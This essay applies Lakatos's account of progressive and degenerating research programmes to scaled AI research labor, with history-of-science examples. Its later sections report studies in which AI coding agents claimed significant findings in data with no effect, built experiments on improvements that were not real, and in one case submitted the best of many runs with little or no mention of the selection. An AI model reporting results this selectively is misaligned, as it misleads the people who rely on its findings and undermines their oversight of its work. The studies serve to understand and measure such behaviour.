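# Progressive and degenerating research programmes under massively scaled research labor

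## Hard core, protective belt and the test of progress

The Hungarian philosopher Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) set out the methodology of scientific research programmes, a theory of how to judge science, in papers of 1968 and 1970. It applies to research programmes, each of which is a series of theories that share a central claim and a plan for developing it. A programme is progressive when changes to its theories lead to new facts, and degenerating when the changes only accommodate known problems. Lakatos's standard examples were Newton's theory of gravitation for progress and Marxism for degeneration.

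Lakatos started from the philosopher Karl Popper's criterion that a theory is scientific only if its supporters will name in advance an observation that would make them give it up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes Lakatos's methodology as a radical revision of that criterion. Lakatos objected that the best science fails it. As Lakatos (1978) recalls in *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, which reprints the 1970 paper, Newton's theory could not properly explain even the moon's motion when he published it, yet Newtonians kept the theory. An anomaly is an observation that conflicts with a programme's current theory, and Lakatos thought every programme has plenty of them at every stage. If he was right, counting anomalies cannot separate good programmes from bad ones. The logic of testing also explains why scientists who live with anomalies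 are not necessarily cheating.

### Duhem's problem

The French physicist Pierre Duhem saw the difficulty first. Brenner (1990), in *Holism a century ago*, dates his first statement of it to 1894, some twelve years before Duhem gathered his views on method in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (English translation 1954). To get a prediction out of a theory, a physicist has to add a good deal to it: where things are at the start, how the instruments work, what other forces are present. Write C for the theory, A₁ to Aₙ for these auxiliary hypotheses, and O for the observation they jointly predict. When O fails to appear, the physicist reasons by modus tollens, the rule that a false consequence makes its premise false:

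If C and A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ, then O.

Not O.

Therefore, not (C and A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ).

The last line is equivalent to "not C, or not A₁, or not A₂, … or not Aₙ". This means at least one member of the group is false, but it doesn't tell us which. *Five Duhemian Theses* (1975) quotes Duhem on this point: "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed".

Lakatos gives the example of a thread with a tensile strength of one pound and a load of two pounds. Threads break when their load exceeds their tensile strength, so this one should have broken, but it did not. A magnet hidden in the ceiling may have pulled the iron weight up, dampness may have strengthened the thread, or the scales may have been wrong. Or the thread may have broken, and the laboratory assistants, who disliked the professor's politics, falsely reported that it held. One could even classify it as a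 "superthread" that never breaks. Such explanations can be added without end, because changing some distant part of what we believe can always restore consistency.

Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine thesis, after Duhem and the American philosopher W. V. Quine. Lakatos distinguished a weak reading from a strong one. The weak reading is that no experiment can refute a single, narrowly chosen hypothesis in isolation, and that a theory can be revised in indefinitely many ways to fit a conflicting result. Lakatos accepted this as trivially true, but he rejected the strong reading, which adds that there is no rational rule for choosing among the revisions. Duhem had left the choice to the physicist's good sense, which to Lakatos meant leaving it to taste and fashion. Since Lakatos held that a rational choice was possible, he had to supply a rule for making it.

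### The parts of a programme

Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, began by describing how scientists place the blame when a prediction fails. The hard core of a programme is the set of central claims that its workers agree not to blame. In Newton's programme these are the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. The protective belt is the set of auxiliary hypotheses that workers change instead, such as hypotheses about the number and masses of the planets, how the atmosphere bends light, and how a telescope forms an image. A fix is a change to the belt that removes an anomaly. In the scheme above, C is the core and the As are the belt.

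Newton's laws are irrefutable because Newtonians decided to treat them that way, not because of how they are worded. Lakatos calls the rule behind that decision the negative heuristic, which forbids directing modus tollens at the core. He adds in a footnote to the 1970 paper that a core takes shape slowly, through a long period of trial and error.

The positive heuristic is the programme's plan for building and improving the belt. Newton's work is an example. He began with a single planet circling a fixed sun, treating both as points. This model violated his third law, which requires the planet to pull on the sun as well, so he let both revolve around their common centre of gravity. Next he added more planets, each attracted by the sun but not by the others. Then he replaced the points with balls, and according to Lakatos, the mathematics of this step delayed the *Principia* by more than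 a decade. He went on to add spin and wobble, then the pull of the planets on one another, and only then began to look anxiously at the data. Some of it fitted very well and some did not, and he moved on to planets that bulge.

Newton took hardly any of these steps in response to an observation. He knew that his early models were false and roughly how he would replace them, so he would have learned little from a mismatch between one of them and how the planets actually moved. Workers in a healthy programme list their anomalies and put them aside, expecting to deal with them later in the plan. Once the plan yields no new work, they have only the anomalies to guide them.

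### What counts as progress

So far this would license any amount of stubbornness. The restraint comes from a condition on the fixes. Take the successive theories of a programme, T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, where each alters the belt of the one before in order to deal with an anomaly, and each keeps whatever its predecessor got right. The series is theoretically progressive if each new theory predicts some fact that nobody had reason to expect from the old one. It is empirically progressive if observation confirms some of those predictions. A programme is progressive when it meets both conditions. It is degenerating when its fixes predict nothing new, or when their new predictions fail. (A fix that predicts nothing new is ad hoc in the plainest of several senses of that term, and philosophers disagree about what makes a fact "new".)

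The return of Halley's comet is the kind of success Lakatos had in mind. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to forecast it, and the comet came back after both men had died. Lakatos's example of the opposite was Marxism, though he granted that its early predictions were bold. One was that the first socialist revolution would break out in the most industrialised society. When it came in Russia instead, Marxists explained why after the event, and they later did the same for the risings in Berlin and Budapest. This history is open to dispute, since Lakatos had been a Stalinist in his youth and wrote about Marxism as an opponent. But it shows clearly enough how a theory can be changed to remove an anomaly without predicting anything new.

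Analysis can usually show whether a fix has new content as soon as the fix is written down, though Lakatos later qualified this because a fact may look new only in hindsight. Confirming that content can take decades. He therefore required new content at every step but confirmation only "intermittently", and he never said how long the intervals may be. He remarked that the word leaves room for dogmatic adherence to a programme within the bounds of rationality.

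### The misbehaving planet

An imaginary case in Lakatos's 1970 paper shows how much room this leaves. A physicist before Einstein's time uses Newton's mechanics, his law of gravitation and the accepted starting conditions to calculate the path of a small, newly discovered planet. The planet strays from that path. The physicist keeps Newton's theory and proposes that an unknown second planet is pulling the first one aside, then calculates the second planet's mass and orbit. It is too small for any existing telescope to show, so an astronomer applies for a grant to build a larger one. Three years later the new telescope is ready, but it does not show the second planet.

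The physicist now suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust hides it. He calculates the cloud's location and properties, and asks for money to send up a satellite. The satellite finds no cloud. He then says that a magnetic field in that region must have disturbed the satellite's instruments. A second satellite goes up to look for the field and finds none. Either somebody proposes another auxiliary hypothesis, or the episode is forgotten in old journals.

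If any of these searches had succeeded, Newtonians would have celebrated a triumph. None did, but the failures left the standing of Newton's theory unchanged. The reason, which comes from Duhem, is that the theory rules out the planet's actual path only if no other relevant cause is at work anywhere in the universe, and nobody can observe that such a cause is absent everywhere. Logic therefore sets no limit on the number of possible fixes, and Lakatos also saw no "predictable or ascertainable limitation on human imagination" in inventing new theories with new content.

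Lakatos wavered on what the story shows. In the 1968 version, the satellite also fails to find the cloud and the physicist blames the theory behind the satellite's instruments, but the next version of the theory is confirmed, and Lakatos calls the whole sequence an outstanding success. In the 1970 paper, he tells the story as a string of failures, then some thirty pages later refers back to it as a case in which observation eventually bore out every prediction.

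Every fix in the story has new content by Lakatos's own definitions, because an instrument might have found the planet, the cloud or the field. Both tellings are therefore theoretically progressive throughout. They differ only in whether the instruments find anything, and a physicist waiting for the second satellite cannot know which story he is in.

Real programmes have waited much longer than that. In 1815 the English chemist William Prout proposed that all atoms are compounds of hydrogen atoms, so every pure element should have a whole-number atomic weight. But chlorine's measured weight was about 35.5. Prout's followers blamed impure samples, and over the following decades they overturned one accepted method of purification after another. In 1860 the chemist Jean Stas gave up and declared the idea without foundation. Others carried on, including William Crookes, who in the 1880s proposed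 new theories of separation that turned out to be false. Hardly anybody had thought to question the false assumption that chemical methods can always separate two pure elements. Ernest Rutherford's school worked out only after 1910 that different kinds of atom can behave identically in every chemical reaction and still differ in weight. Lakatos counted the programme a success with considerable hitches. But it is hard to say what Stas had overlooked, given the evidence available in 1860.

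### Normal science, good and bad

The American historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn explained this persistence differently. He argued that most of the time scientists do normal science, in which they take a shared framework, or paradigm, for granted and solve puzzles within it. If a puzzle resists solution, they blame the scientist before they blame the paradigm. They criticise the paradigm only in rare crises, when unsolved puzzles have shaken their confidence in it, and they may then adopt a new one. Lakatos, an unsympathetic reader, read Kuhn as saying that this change resembles a religious conversion and that no rules of reason govern it.

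Lakatos accepted much of Kuhn's description of normal science. He called it "nothing but a research programme that has achieved monopoly", though he thought such monopolies were rarer and less healthy than Kuhn did. He thought Kuhn lacked a way to tell "good, progressive normal science" from the "bad, degenerating" kind. Researchers in both may be equally busy and confident. Degeneration is a fact about a programme's record of predictions, so it can set in while researchers are still content. The state of mind that Kuhn called a crisis may come late or not at all.

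By this standard, a programme is no better for having more people work on it or believe in it. But the number and talent of its scientists do affect what happens to it. Lakatos observed that a programme is very difficult to defeat when talented, imaginative scientists support it, and he thought creative imagination was likely to find new confirming evidence even for an absurd programme "if the search has sufficient drive". He was writing about human scientists, whose numbers are always limited.

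### Research labor at scale

AI has loosened that limit. Scaled research labor is research work that people can multiply many times over at low cost, chiefly by running AI agents in parallel. An agent is a program built around an AI model that works on a task over many steps, running code and looking things up. In the planet story, such labor could take over the physicist's desk work of thinking of the cloud, calculating its position and planning the search, but it would not by itself put a satellite into orbit.

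The best-known case so far comes from mathematics. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), OpenAI set roughly 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 and had a solution after about 88 hours. The problem is whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. The agents proved that a fluid which starts smoothly, under a smooth outside force, can reach infinite speed in a finite time. A customer would have paid about $15 million for a similar effort. If all 10,000 agents ran throughout, that is about $17 per agent per hour, well below a mathematician's pay. Mathematicians have disputed how much OpenAI owed to others' unpublished work, but not the size of the workforce. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company asked some groups of agents to prove that the equations never break down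 and others to disprove it. Staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then passed the most useful findings from one group to another.

A proof is not an empirical test, however. Lean, the software that checked this one, verifies that each step follows from the steps before it, without using any observations of fluids. Real fluids cannot move infinitely fast, as OpenAI points out, so the result concerns the equations and the point at which they stop being a usable model. The agents also had no hard core to protect, since the company had assigned agents to both sides of the question, and their finished work could be checked by machine. An empirical programme has no such checker, so when a prediction fails, its workers are left with several things that could be at fault.

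Adding scaled research labor to a programme of that kind raises two questions. The first is whether the extra labor would hide degeneration, by supplying fixes for as long as someone pays for them, or expose it sooner. The second is whether any researcher, human or AI, can rationally give up a hard core while others are still extending the programme. Lakatos thought it was not dishonest to stay with a degenerating programme and try to turn it round, so long as the record stays public, but that does not settle whether leaving can be rational.

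## Novel predictions and ad hoc fixes

Extra labor could hide or expose degeneration, depending on how one recognises it. Lakatos judged a programme by whether its fixes predict new facts. But a fix can fall short in several ways, and philosophers have disagreed for half a century about which facts count as new.

### Three senses of ad hoc

Lakatos distinguished three senses in which a fix can be ad hoc, and numbered them:

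- Ad hoc₁: the fix predicts nothing beyond what the theory before it predicted.
- Ad hoc₂: the fix makes new predictions, but they all fail.
- Ad hoc₃: the fix makes new predictions and some succeed, but it does not come from the programme's positive heuristic.

On Lakatos's account, Galileo's theory that bodies on earth naturally move in circles was ad hoc₁, because Aristotle's physics and Copernicus's astronomy had already ruled out everything that it ruled out. The theory of radiation that Niels Bohr, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater published in 1924, which gave up the strict conservation of energy, was ad hoc₂ because its new predictions all turned out wrong.

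Max Planck's first formula for the radiation of hot bodies, from 1900, was ad hoc₃. It fitted the measurements of Otto Lummer and Ernst Pringsheim very well, but no research plan had led Planck to it. He was unhappy with it, describing it as a law "disclosed by a lucky intuition", and began looking for its physical meaning on the day he wrote it down. The explanation he found later that year started the research programme of quantum theory. So an ad hoc₃ fix can still be worth having if somebody later finds the research plan it belongs to.

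Lakatos criticized social psychology much more harshly, because he thought its researchers strung such fixes together without any unifying idea. He relied on the American psychologist Paul Meehl, who observed in 1967 that better instruments and more data make a theory harder to confirm in physics but easier to confirm in psychology. Physicists usually predict a quantity, which a more exact measurement can contradict. Psychologists often predict only that two groups will differ, and enough data will show a difference between almost any two groups.

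To tell whether a fix is ad hoc₃, one has to compare it with the research plan, since counting successful predictions will not reveal this fault. Researchers can always redescribe their plan afterwards to include whatever worked, so the charge is only as reliable as the record of what the plan was beforehand.

### Mercury and the date of a discovery

Lakatos at first counted a fact as novel only if nobody knew it when the theory appeared. He most valued facts that a rival programme forbade or that nobody would have looked for without the theory. One of his favourite examples was the bending of starlight by the sun, which Einstein's theory of general relativity predicted before anyone had measured it.

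John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes had both objected to giving dates this much importance. Keynes argued that how strongly evidence supports a theory does not depend on which came first. Mercury's orbit illustrates the objection. Its perihelion, the point nearest the sun, slowly shifts. The pull of the other planets explains most of this movement, but Newton's theory leaves about 43 arcseconds a century unexplained (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported the discrepancy in 1859. Einstein showed in November 1915 that general relativity yields the missing amount, and physicists have counted this among the best evidence for the theory ever since. By Lakatos's original definition it is no evidence at all, because astronomers had known of the discrepancy for 56 years, though the same calculation would have counted if they had measured the orbit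 later.

In 1973 Elie Zahar, a philosopher who worked with Lakatos, proposed an amendment that Lakatos adopted. Under it, a known fact also counts as novel if it was not part of the problem the theorist built the theory to solve. Lakatos wrote that Mercury's orbit, for example, had played no role in Einstein's original design. The amendment also helped Copernicus's programme, which under the original definition had no confirmed novel fact until some seventy years after he published it.

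Einstein's letters contradict the claim that Mercury's motion was not part of the problem he set out to solve. In December 1907 he wrote to Conrad Habicht that he hoped to explain it with a new theory of gravitation. In 1913 he and Michele Besso tested an early version of the theory on Mercury and got 18 arcseconds per century, which was too small, and he later listed this failure among his reasons for dropping that version. Mercury's motion therefore does not count as novel by the letter of Zahar's definition.

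The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) reports that Michael Gardner separated two ideas of novelty that Zahar had treated as one. A fact may be novel because it lies outside the problem the theorist was trying to solve, or because the theorist did not use it in building the theory. The precession of Mercury's orbit has a stronger claim to novelty in the second sense, because Einstein hoped for the right figure but his finished equations contained no constant that he could adjust to get it.

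### Facts a theory needs and facts it yields

Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, built his account on adjustable constants of this kind, which he calls free parameters. His example is the wave theory of light. Its core says that light consists of waves, but not how long the waves are. Suppose a physicist shines light from a sodium lamp through two slits a distance d apart. On a screen at distance D, she measures the distance X from the central bright band to the next one. The theory then gives the wavelength λ:

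λ = dX / √(X² + D²)

With this wavelength, the theory entails the pattern she measured. The measurement is an excellent reason to prefer this wavelength to any other if light is a wave, but it is no reason to believe that light is a wave. Worrall calls such support conditional, and he finds the same thing in creationism. Someone who already believes that God made the world in 4004 BC can learn from each fossil what God chose to put in the rocks, but no fossil supports that belief.

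Evidence can support the core in two ways. The physicist may use the wavelength to predict a different pattern, such as the one behind a single slit, and then observe it. Or a fact may follow from the core with hardly any help. Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars but sometimes turns back for a while. Ptolemy, who put the earth at the centre, had to give Mars a second circle of the right size and speed to reproduce this. Copernicus needed only the assumption that the earth circles the sun faster than Mars does and periodically overtakes it. Astronomers had known about the reversals for centuries, yet on Worrall's account Copernicus predicted them. (Worrall means the bare fact that Mars turns back. To get the amounts right, both men needed adjustments.)

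Alan Musgrave had objected to Zahar that if two scientists reached the same theory by different routes, one using a certain fact and the other not, the fact would support the theory only for the one who had not used it. Worrall's account avoids this because support depends on whether anyone would need the fact to arrive at the theory. But the account requires a judgment about which extra assumptions are natural. Worrall admits that Copernicus's core does not entail the reversals by itself, since one could give Mars a further motion that cancels the effect whenever the earth overtakes it. He rightly calls this assumption monstrous, but that judgment takes good sense, and Lakatos had criticised Duhem for relying on good sense.

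### Four tests of the definitions

When Uranus strayed from its calculated path, Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently used the deviations to work out where an unseen planet could be causing them. Johann Galle found the planet, Neptune, on 23 September 1846, within a degree of the place Le Verrier had given. In 1859 Le Verrier explained a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit in the same way, by proposing a planet, or a group of small bodies, closer to the sun. An amateur astronomer soon reported seeing the planet cross the sun, and astronomers named it Vulcan, but decades of searching failed to find it.

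The Neptune and Vulcan hypotheses both made new predictions, and both followed directly from the Newtonian programme. In Worrall's terms, the deviations of Uranus only fixed the free parameters of the Neptune hypothesis, and the support for Newton's core theory came from the observation of Neptune. The Vulcan hypothesis turned out to be ad hoc₂, meaning that its new predictions were not confirmed, but no one could have known this in 1859 from examining the hypothesis alone. Any rule strict enough to reject Vulcan in advance would also have rejected Neptune.

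Zahar's definition of ad hoc₂, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, is broader and also covers fixes whose predictions are still untested. By that definition, the Neptune hypothesis was ad hoc₂ for about three weeks, between Le Verrier's final calculation and Galle's observation. It seems better to call such a fix untested and keep the term for fixes whose predictions have failed. If AI agents propose fixes much faster than laboratories can test them, Zahar's definition would make nearly all of those fixes ad hoc₂.

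The contraction hypothesis is a harder case. Physicists in the 1880s thought light was a wave in an invisible medium, the ether, through which the earth was moving. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley split a beam of light, sent the halves along two arms at right angles, and looked for the difference in travel time that the earth's motion should cause. They found no sign of it. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz each suggested that bodies shrink along the direction of their motion through the ether, by the factor √(1 − v²/c²), where v is the body's speed and c the speed of light. At the earth's orbital speed, the contraction is about one part in 200 million, just enough to cancel the expected difference in travel time.

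Lakatos classed Lorentz's contraction hypothesis as ad hoc₂, a fix that makes new predictions but has none confirmed, although it looks like a fix with no new content. The experimental evidence supports him. If contraction is the only effect, an instrument with arms of unequal length should show a shift as the earth's speed through the ether changes. Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike reported in 1932 that they found no such shift. By then, however, Lorentz's theory included much more than the contraction. *Reconsidering a Scientific Revolution* treats the contraction as one case of a more general assumption, that the laws governing matter share a symmetry Lorentz had proved for the laws of electromagnetism. That assumption also makes moving clocks run slow, which would explain Kennedy and Thorndike's result. The contraction was therefore less isolated than it looks, though Lorentz still needed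 the general assumption to accommodate negative results.

In 1914, James Chadwick found that the electrons from radioactive beta decay have a continuous range of energies. Some of the energy seemed to be missing, and Bohr was ready to give up conservation of energy. Wolfgang Pauli proposed in 1930 that an unseen particle, the neutrino, carries the missing energy away. As late as 1936, Paul Dirac mocked the neutrino as an unobservable particle that existed only to make the energy balance. But Lakatos points out that Pauli's idea had a consequence that was untested when he proposed it: the electrons' energies must have a clear upper limit. Experiments published in 1934 supported this.

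The neutrino was therefore neither ad hoc₁ nor ad hoc₂. Even so, Lakatos found no serious sign of progress by 1936 in the programme that Enrico Fermi had built on it, and he was doubtful about the years up to 1950. Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected neutrinos directly in 1956. In a looser usage, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects with Jarrett Leplin, a fix is ad hoc if it hides deep problems in a theory that needs real revision. A physicist in 1930 could reasonably, but wrongly, have called the neutrino ad hoc in this sense.

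Lakatos credits the Copernicans with predicting the phases of Venus, and says that followers of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe explained them only afterwards, by adjusting their system. Through a telescope, Venus shows phases like the moon's, from a thin crescent to nearly full. In the usual version of Ptolemy's system, Venus always stays between the earth and the sun, so it should never look more than a crescent. Copernicus's system requires the whole range, which Galileo observed in 1610 (Lakatos dates the confirmation to 1616).

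The phases of Venus are doubtful evidence for Copernicus's system over Tycho's. In the system Tycho published in 1588, the planets circle the sun while the sun circles the earth. Venus, the sun and the earth have the same relative positions as in Copernicus's system, so the same phases follow without adjustment. On Worrall's account, the phases should therefore support both systems and count only against Ptolemy's. Copernicans may have derived the phases first, but that would not make them better evidence for Copernicus's theory.

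Ptolemy's followers seem to have missed a success of their own in much the same way. Worrall notes that the second circle brings Mars closest to the earth, and so makes it brightest, just when it turns back. The prediction is correct, but as far as he can tell no Ptolemaic astronomer ever remarked on it. With cheap enough labor, agents could work out the consequences of every rival programme at once, so being the first to draw a consequence would mean much less.

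### Problems of a programme's own making

Lakatos thought that programmes that make no predictions about the world could degenerate too. His example was the inductive logic of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted rules for calculating how strongly a body of evidence supports a theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of Lakatos's account, Carnap had to solve a series of smaller problems to solve his original one. He solved some of them, the others led to still smaller problems, and so on. The steady results made the programme look busy and progressive to the people in it, but their work had moved from the question of how facts support scientific theories to technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn.

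Lakatos did not object to researchers changing problems, since they may come upon a better one. He called the shift degenerating when the new problems are less interesting than the old ones. In extreme cases, he wrote, one may solve "no other problems but those which one has oneself created".

Newton also set himself problems that nobody had asked about, such as the path of a single point circling a fixed sun, but his answers helped explain the planets, as he had set out to do. Whether Carnap's answers helped with his original problem is a matter of opinion, and the usual verdict at the time was that Carnap had won his long argument with Popper. This form of degeneration is harder to detect than a run of failed predictions, because every small problem may have a correct answer. Agents could prove thousands of lemmas in such a programme, and a proof checker like Lean could verify them all,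 without anyone learning whether the work still bears on the original problem.

### Facts in the training data

Zahar's amendment only works if one can find out which facts a theorist used to build a theory. Letters and notebooks sometimes show this for a human theorist. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, someone who knows a fact may fit a theory to it unconsciously, and Gardner concluded that the best available test is whether the theorist knew the fact.

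The difficulty is greater with an AI model trained on the whole scientific literature, which reports nearly every well-known result. No notebook shows which of those reports shaped a hypothesis that the model later produces, and the model's own explanation of its reasoning may leave some of them out. So it seems the model may have used any fact on record before its training. The only facts that clearly count as novel are those discovered later and those the developers withheld from training. This is an inference from accounts that philosophers wrote with human theorists in mind.

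A thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher shows why the distinction matters. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, recites the results and predicts heads for the next toss. Another predicts all 100 tosses before the first one, with heads for the last, and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust the second person's prediction of heads more, since that person seems to have a reliable method. A model that reproduces results from its training data is like the person who watched the tosses.

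Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober offered a statistical reason for withholding data in 2004. All measurements contain errors, and a theory with enough adjustable parameters will fit the errors along with the pattern, which makes its later predictions worse. Their account uses a formula by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, who estimated the predictive accuracy of a model M as

log Pr(data | L(M)) − k

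where L(M) is the version of M that fits the data best and k is the number of adjustable parameters. Every extra parameter must improve the fit by enough to pay for itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hitchcock and Sober argue that if we can calculate this score for two theories, it makes no further difference which theorist predicted the data and which fitted them. If we do not know how a theorist arrived at a theory, success on data that the theorist had not seen is a sign that the theory does not overfit.

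Worrall's version partly solves the problem for known facts. If a fact follows from the core with no parameter fitted to it, anyone can check the derivation, whatever the training data contained. But the derivation doesn't show how the system chose the theory. Suppose a system generates 10,000 cores and keeps the one from which the known facts follow most naturally. It has used those facts to select the theory, even without fitting a parameter to them. Einstein did the same on a very small scale when he dropped the version that gave 18 arcseconds. Choosing one theory from 10,000 takes about as much information as making thirteen yes-or-no choices, so a match far too exact for that much selection to explain would still be impressive. Judging this, however, requires knowing how many candidates the system discarded.

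A fact discovered after a model's training can test a new theory only if existing programmes do not predict it. Halley's comet will return in 2061, long after any present model was trained, but predicting its return would not count in a new theory's favour, because everyone already expects it. To withhold a known fact from a model, developers must remove every text that reports or implies it. For Mercury's 43 arcseconds, that would mean removing most of what physicists have written about general relativity. Training a model only on old texts is simpler, but leaves it with much less to work from. If the finished system can search the web, developers would also have to restrict its searches, because it might otherwise find the fact.

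## The argument that more labor hides degeneration

A reader who sees a confirmed prediction does not usually see the predictions that failed before it. The argument that scaled research labor would hide degeneration starts from there:

1. Workers can always find another fix for an anomaly.
2. More labor finds fixes faster.
3. Some fixes make new predictions that come true by luck.
4. Researchers report successes more often than failures.
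5. So, given enough labor, a failing programme looks progressive.

Duhem's logic supports the first premise, and the second depends mostly on price. Suppose an agent needs an hour to devise a fix and derive a prediction from it. A customer would have paid $17 an hour for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents, and at that rate a thousand fixes would cost about $17,000. The premises about luck and reporting need more argument.

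Chance confirmations matter more under Lakatos's own standard, because he required confirmation only intermittently and wrote that "the few crucial excess-verifying instances are decisive". He added in a footnote that a theorist with a good plan is encouraged by confirmations and not discouraged by refutations. That is reasonable for a few people who test a few predictions a year, but researchers who test enough predictions will see some confirmed by chance.

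### Counting lucky confirmations

Imagine a programme whose fixes are no better than guesses. Each fix makes one new prediction, which has a 5% chance of coming true by luck. If the predictions are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of n fixes succeeds is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

For twenty fixes this is 64%. For 1,000 fixes it is practically certain, and the expected number of successes is 1,000 × 0.05 = 50. Compare a sound programme, in which 30% of new predictions come true:

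| Programme | Fixes | Expected successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesswork, few workers | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Guesswork, many agents | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Sound, few workers | 20 | 6 | 30% |

Dividing successes by attempts correctly ranks the sound programme above the guesswork of many agents, even though the guesswork produces far more successes in total. Twenty attempts are enough to tell the two apart fairly well, because guesswork produces six or more successes in twenty only about once in 3,000 times. But the success rate is reliable only if the list of attempts is complete. A group that made 3,000 batches of twenty guesses and published only its best batch could expect to match the sound programme's record.

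Lakatos judged series of theories, but luck can also produce a series of successful predictions. Suppose each fix has a 1 in 20 chance of making a prediction that succeeds by luck, and workers adopt a fix only after its prediction succeeds, then build the next fix on it. Each success takes twenty attempts on average, so a chain of ten "confirmed" steps takes about 200. A reader who thought those ten steps were the only ones tried would put the odds of such luck at 1 in 20¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. At one test a month, 200 attempts would take almost seventeen years. A group that could test a hundred fixes at once would usually complete the chain in ten rounds.

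In practice, fixes within a programme share assumptions, so their successes would cluster. Some worthless programmes would then have many successes by chance while others had none, and people would mostly hear about the lucky ones.

### What agents report when there is nothing to find

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, came close to running this experiment. They simulated data from an imaginary employment-support programme with 2,000 participants, half of them randomly chosen to receive support. The support had no effect on any of nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, each measured at two dates. They asked AI coding agents to explore the data and give a team one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate its next study.

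By convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time. In datasets with no real effect, an analyst who chose a single test beforehand would therefore report a false effect about one time in twenty. The four agents reported a false effect in 54% (Claude Opus 5.5) to 98% (GPT-6-Luna) of such datasets. An analyst would have to pick the best of about 76 independent tests to reach 98%. When the researchers ran the agents' chosen analyses on new datasets, again with no effect, only 4% to 6% of the results were significant.

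The agents chose their analyses after looking at the data, so they had predicted nothing in Lakatos's sense, but a reader of the finished report could easily mistake the finding for a successful prediction. Asking the agents for a compelling finding also pushed them towards one, although the instructions encouraged them to discuss how exploratory it was. The same thing happens in forecasting. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) let four agents choose a model for forecasting investment returns and say whether it would beat the historical average. When there was nothing to predict, all four produced false positives more often than a conventional statistical test.

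Agents also build chains of experiments on lucky results. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the logs of agents that were trying to shorten the training of a small language model. Only 16% of the experiments that the agents took for improvements had beaten the best result so far. Running the same set-up twice changed the result by more than most of the agents' modifications did. Yet 60% of the agents' follow-up experiments (194 of 324) built on an improvement that was not real. In a chip-design task, 29% of the claimed improvements were real.

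The evidence on selective reporting is mixed. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a case study in which agents made many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this in passing or not at all. Without this selection, little of the claimed improvement remained. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports two case studies in which agents began with marketable claims but dropped them in favour of negative results. The researchers read the agents' code and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments.

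*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) gives an example that falls between these. Two coding agents had instructions to pick, among defensible analyses, the one whose result was closest to a hypothesis. One agent kept its thresholds the same, but in five runs out of twenty, up from one, it counted the hypothesis as supported if either of two measures agreed with it. If each measure has a 5% chance of agreeing by luck, this rule nearly doubles the chance of a false success.

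How selectively agents report seems to depend a good deal on what people ask of them. But the fourth premise could still be true even if every agent were honest. If a thousand agents report faithfully, but journals, funders and readers pay attention only to the fifty that succeeded, the programme looks as progressive as it would if the other 950 had hidden their results.

### When better data make a test easier

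The calculation assumed that a worthless theory's predictions are seldom confirmed. Meehl (1967), in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, argued that in much of psychology about half of such a theory's predictions are confirmed, and that better data raise the rate to that level.

A psychologist tests a prediction that one group will score higher than another by trying to reject the null hypothesis that the groups do not differ. Meehl thought this hypothesis was practically always false, because almost everything about people is slightly related to everything else. He and David Lykken were analysing data on more than 55,000 Minnesota high-school seniors. Among 45 variables, including birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking, 91% of the pairs were significantly related.

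He then imagined two urns, one full of theories and the other full of experiments. Someone draws one of each at random, so the theory has nothing to do with the experiment. The groups in the experiment still differ, and half the time the difference lies in the direction the theory predicts. An experiment sensitive enough to detect every difference will therefore support a worthless theory half the time.

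For example, suppose the true difference is always a twentieth of a standard deviation, in a random direction. A one-sided test at the 5% level then supports the worthless theory about 6% of the time with 100 people in each group, 15% with 1,000, and 49% with 10,000.

In physics, where theories usually predict quantities, more exact measurements make lucky successes rarer. Le Verrier predicted Neptune's position to within a degree. A random guess along the band of sky where the planets move would come that close about once in 180 tries, and within a tenth of a degree about once in 1,800.

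With Meehl's one-half in place of the 5%, twenty worthless fixes produce ten successes, against six for the sound programme. So success rates can also mislead, unless one compares them with the rate that guessing would achieve on the same predictions. A rate of 30% is impressive if luck gives 5% but poor if luck gives 50%. Meehl complained that reviewers of the psychological literature would instead "count noses" and think a theory in good shape if it had somewhat more confirmations than refutations. He allowed that his argument was less convincing for experiments in which researchers randomly assign people to groups, though he believed it held there too.

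Lakatos discussed these matters with Meehl in Minneapolis in 1969 and came to wonder whether statistical techniques in the social sciences were mainly "a machinery for producing phoney corroborations", which gave an appearance of progress where there was none. He called the result intellectual pollution and hoped his methodology might help to stem it. Both men were thinking of human researchers with limited time. Agents could supply more fixes and analyse much more data, and each would add to the false successes in fields that test only the direction of a difference.

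Meehl's problem seems to have no easy solution in psychology. In *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman recommends that psychologists build the best models they can and replace them as they fail. He does not advise them to make predictions like those of physics, because he thinks any model that did so would grossly oversimplify human behaviour. His advice may well be good, but the problem remains for anyone who keeps testing only for whether a difference exists.

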